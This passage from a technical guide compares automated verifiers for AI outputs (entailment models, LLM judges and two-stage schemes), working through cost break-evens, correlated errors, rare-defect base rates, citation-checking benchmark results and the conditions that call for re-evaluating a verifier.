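| Entailment model | $13,505 + 1,000m | $16,505 | $23,505 |
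| Judge | $9,650 + 500m | $11,150 | $14,650 |
| Entailment model, then judge | $4,134 + 1,400m | $8,334 | $18,134 |

If m is the cost of a missed defect, the judge and the two-stage scheme cost the same when 9,650 + 500m = 4,134 + 1,400m, which gives m = $6.13. The judge is cheapest above that, the two-stage scheme is cheapest between about $1.15 and $6.13, and checking nothing is cheapest below about $1.15. The entailment model on its own is never the best choice, because for an extra $395 the judge saves 4,250 reviews and catches 500 more defects.

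The retailer could also flag every answer that either scheme flags. This would catch 98% of defects and wrongly flag 14.5% of sound answers. It would be cheaper than using the judge alone if a missed defect costs more than about $23.

With the same error rates, the judge is cheaper for the shop, where 10% of replies are defective, a review costs $3 and a wrong promise costs $20. Based on the shop's own running costs, the total per 1,000 replies would be about $610 with the judge and $800 with the two-stage scheme.

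### Why a weighted sum misleads

Many teams would compare the three schemes by giving each one marks and adding them up. Suppose the best scheme on each criterion gets 3 points and the worst gets 1:

| Scheme | Detection | False rejections | Price | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Judge | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Entailment model, then judge | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

All three schemes tie, even though the entailment model is never the cheapest. If the retailer doubles the weight on price, the entailment model wins with 9 points. In this scoring, a $395 saving on running costs counts the same as any other two-point gap, while the difference in false rejections between the entailment model and the two-stage scheme amounts to $9,025 a day in review costs.

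The right weight for each error depends on how common defects are and what a miss costs, so better weights don't solve the problem. If only 1% of the retailer's answers were defective, the judge would become the cheaper choice at about $28 per missed defect instead of $6.13, even though the marks would be the same.

### When two schemes share errors

The 72% and 0.5% are correct only if the two schemes err independently. Researchers often assume this about medical tests, partly because manufacturers typically don't report dependencies between them, as *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* points out. A more general calculation adds a covariance term to each product:

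- share of defects that both flag = d₁d₂ + c_d
- share of sound answers that both flag = f₁f₂ + c_s

Here d is a scheme's detection rate and f is its false rejection rate. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses equivalent formulas to combine tests for an intestinal infection in sheep. If the schemes tend to flag the same answers, both terms are positive, so the combination catches more defects and makes more false rejections than it would if the schemes were independent.

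Do Rosario and Atef's counts show how large this effect can be. The last two columns are calculated for a scheme that flags a claim only if Jev and Astra both do:

| | Jev | Astra | Both, if independent | Both, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 76.8% | 85.9% | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Supported claims flagged | 18.2% | 26.6% | 4.8% | 14.1% |

The combination makes three times as many false rejections as independence predicts.

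Masimov and colleagues found a similar pattern. People checked all 606 of their verifier's flags and judged 235 to be plain mistakes. The second model repeated 113 of those mistakes (48%), although it flagged only 3.7% of the claims the verifier had accepted. Both models received the same prompt and retrieved passages, so an unclear passage could have led both to the same mistake. The second check was still useful because it removed about half of the mistaken flags and kept 234 of the 284 correct ones.

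Suppose the retailer's judge is also 13 times as likely to flag a sound answer when the entailment model has flagged it as when it hasn't. If the judge's overall false rejection rate is still 5%, it would uphold about 30% of the entailment model's mistaken flags instead of 5%.

| How errors overlap | Defects caught | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Two-stage scheme is cheapest if a miss costs |
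|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 72% | 0.5% | 88% | $1.15 to $6.13 |
| Judge upholds 30% of mistaken flags | 72% | 3% | 56% | $1.81 to $3.49 |
| As much overlap as possible | 80% | 5% | 46% | Never |

If the overlap is as large as possible, the two-stage scheme is never the cheapest option. It saves only 500 reviews compared with the judge and misses twice as many defects. The retailer therefore needs to measure the overlap before choosing, by counting the sound answers that both schemes flag in the pilot.

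### Rare defects and the value of a model

When defects are rare, most of even a very accurate verifier's flags can be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an extreme case in which 0.1% of items break a rule, so a false rejection rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all flags wrong.

*HALLMARK* is a benchmark of 2,526 citations, some real and some with errors such as an invented paper or the wrong authors. Kim and colleagues used it to compare language models with bibtex-updater, a rule-based program that looks citations up in bibliographic databases. Because they developed the program alongside the benchmark, they treat the program's results as an upper bound and don't rank it.

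The table shows how the share of flags that are correct depends on how common false citations are. Some figures are calculated from the published error rates.

| Verifier | False citations flagged | Real citations flagged | Flags right if 0.5% are false | If 2% | If 5% | If 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 7% | 25% | 46% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 5% | 16% | 33% | 80% |
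| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 3% | 11% | 24% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 47% |

The verifiers rank in the same order in every column because the order depends only on the detection rate divided by the false rejection rate. This order isn't a good basis for choosing, because Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks above Claude Opus 4.7 but misses more than half of the false citations.

Kim and colleagues estimate that bibtex-updater is two to three orders of magnitude cheaper than the models, but the models cost only $0.17 to $5.00 per 1,000 citations at list prices. If 2% of citations are false, Opus flags about 169 in every 1,000, of which 151 are real citations. At $1 a review, checking the flags costs $169, compared with $5 to run the model.

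Opus catches more false citations than bibtex-updater, so it's worth using if a missed one is costly enough. If 2% of citations are false, Opus catches 1.7 more per 1,000 citations and adds about $108 in review and running costs, so a missed false citation would have to cost more than about $63 to justify using it. If 30% are false, Opus catches 26 more per 1,000 for about $103, and the break-even cost falls to about $4.

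This fits Kim and colleagues' conclusion that models are worth using in a narrow range of settings. These include settings where errors are common, such as queues of suspicious papers and authors' checks of their own work before submission, and processes in which a person will filter out the mistaken flags anyway. The bibtex-updater tool may do worse on material unlike the benchmark, which would lower both break-even costs.

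### Testing a two-stage scheme against simpler ones

Some two-stage schemes send the second verifier the outputs for which the first one's result is uncertain, instead of the ones it flags. Kim and colleagues built one in which bibtex-updater decides most citations and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with search tools, checks the rest. This scheme found 99.0% of false citations and flagged 3.7% of real ones. An earlier version of Sonnet with bibtex-updater as an optional tool also found 99.0% of false citations, but it flagged 43.1% of real ones.

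Sonnet contributed surprisingly little to this success. Of the 1,119 citations in the test, bibtex-updater passed 237 to Sonnet. Sonnet flagged 151 of them, cleared 2 and left 84 undecided, and the published result counts the undecided ones as flagged. Flagging all 237 without using Sonnet would have given almost the same result.

Do Rosario and Atef tested a scheme that kept Jev's verdict when Jev's confidence was high and otherwise sent the claim to Astra, which happened for about 30% of claims. The scheme matched Astra's balanced accuracy (0.741 against 0.738) at a third of the cost. They used a different control, sending Astra a similar share of claims chosen at random, and balanced accuracy was 0.734, too close to Astra's to tell apart on 495 claims. Most of the saving came from using Astra less often, and selecting claims by Jev's confidence may have added little. The scheme cost 61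 times as much as Jev alone for a gain of 0.008, which could also be noise.

The study also measured how much better a scheme looks when the developer chooses and tests its threshold on the same claims. Balanced accuracy appeared to be 0.758 instead of 0.741, and the cost appeared to be $1.62 per 1,000 claims instead of $2.92. A pilot therefore needs separate outputs for setting the threshold and for the final comparison.

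### Two other tasks

Suppose a team wants to mark short factual answers against a key. Stability-based schemes are a poor choice here because they cost more and don't use the key. The remaining candidates are a string rule, a judge that sees the key, and a string rule followed by a judge for the answers that don't match.

The pilot should focus on those unmatched answers. Suppose the rule leaves 2,000 of 10,000 answers unmatched, and 1,500 of those are wrong. A judge that catches 95% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones would flag 1,425 wrong answers and 50 correct ones, so 97% of its flags would be right. On a set with few wrong answers, its flags would be right far less often. The team should also check a small sample of the rule's matches by hand.

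Extracting terms from contracts calls for a different choice. Suppose a model reads each contract and fills in fields such as the notice period and the limit on liability. The verifier needs access to the contract and must detect missing terms as well as wrong ones. An entailment model that checks only the extracted values can't detect missing terms. Whole-answer embeddings are also unsuitable, because they barely distinguish 30 days from 60.

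One remaining scheme requires a quotation for each value and confirms that the quotation is in the contract. Another uses a judge that reads the contract and looks for terms the model left out or misread. If a lawyer's check costs $5 and a wrong liability limit costs $2,000, the limit is worth checking whenever its probability of being wrong is above 0.25%. The team should therefore flag the limit if either scheme flags it. A mistake in the contract's title may cost almost nothing, so the team should choose separately for each field.

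### When to compare again

A team should repeat the comparison when any of the following changes:

- **The generator.** Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o mini check mathematics answers from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Its false acceptance rate rose from 12% for the smallest model to 55% for one with 14 billion parameters, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. These are old models, and each result comes from a single run.
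- **The verifier, even if its name stays the same.** Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in May and again in September 2026 with the same prompt and settings. The share of real citations it flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and the share of false ones from 75.2% to 90.6%.
- **The questions or the source.** GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real citations from 2021 to 2023 but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, most of which appeared after its training data ended. A new refund policy could cause a similar problem for the shop.
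- **The definition of a defect.** If a real paper cited with wrong details doesn't count as a false citation, bibtex-updater alone beats the two-stage scheme in *HALLMARK*.
- **The defect rate or the cost of a miss.** If a missed defect costs the retailer $5, the two-stage scheme is cheaper than the judge only while fewer than about 6.3% of answers are defective, assuming independent errors.

The verifier's own figures may not reveal these changes. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on corrected versions of the answers the verifier had rejected. The verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

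The retailer therefore needs people to read a random sample of the answers the verifier passes. If errors in the two-stage scheme are independent, about 1.5% of passed answers are defective, so a sample of 500 should contain about 7 defects. If the reviewers find 15, the retailer should run the pilot again.
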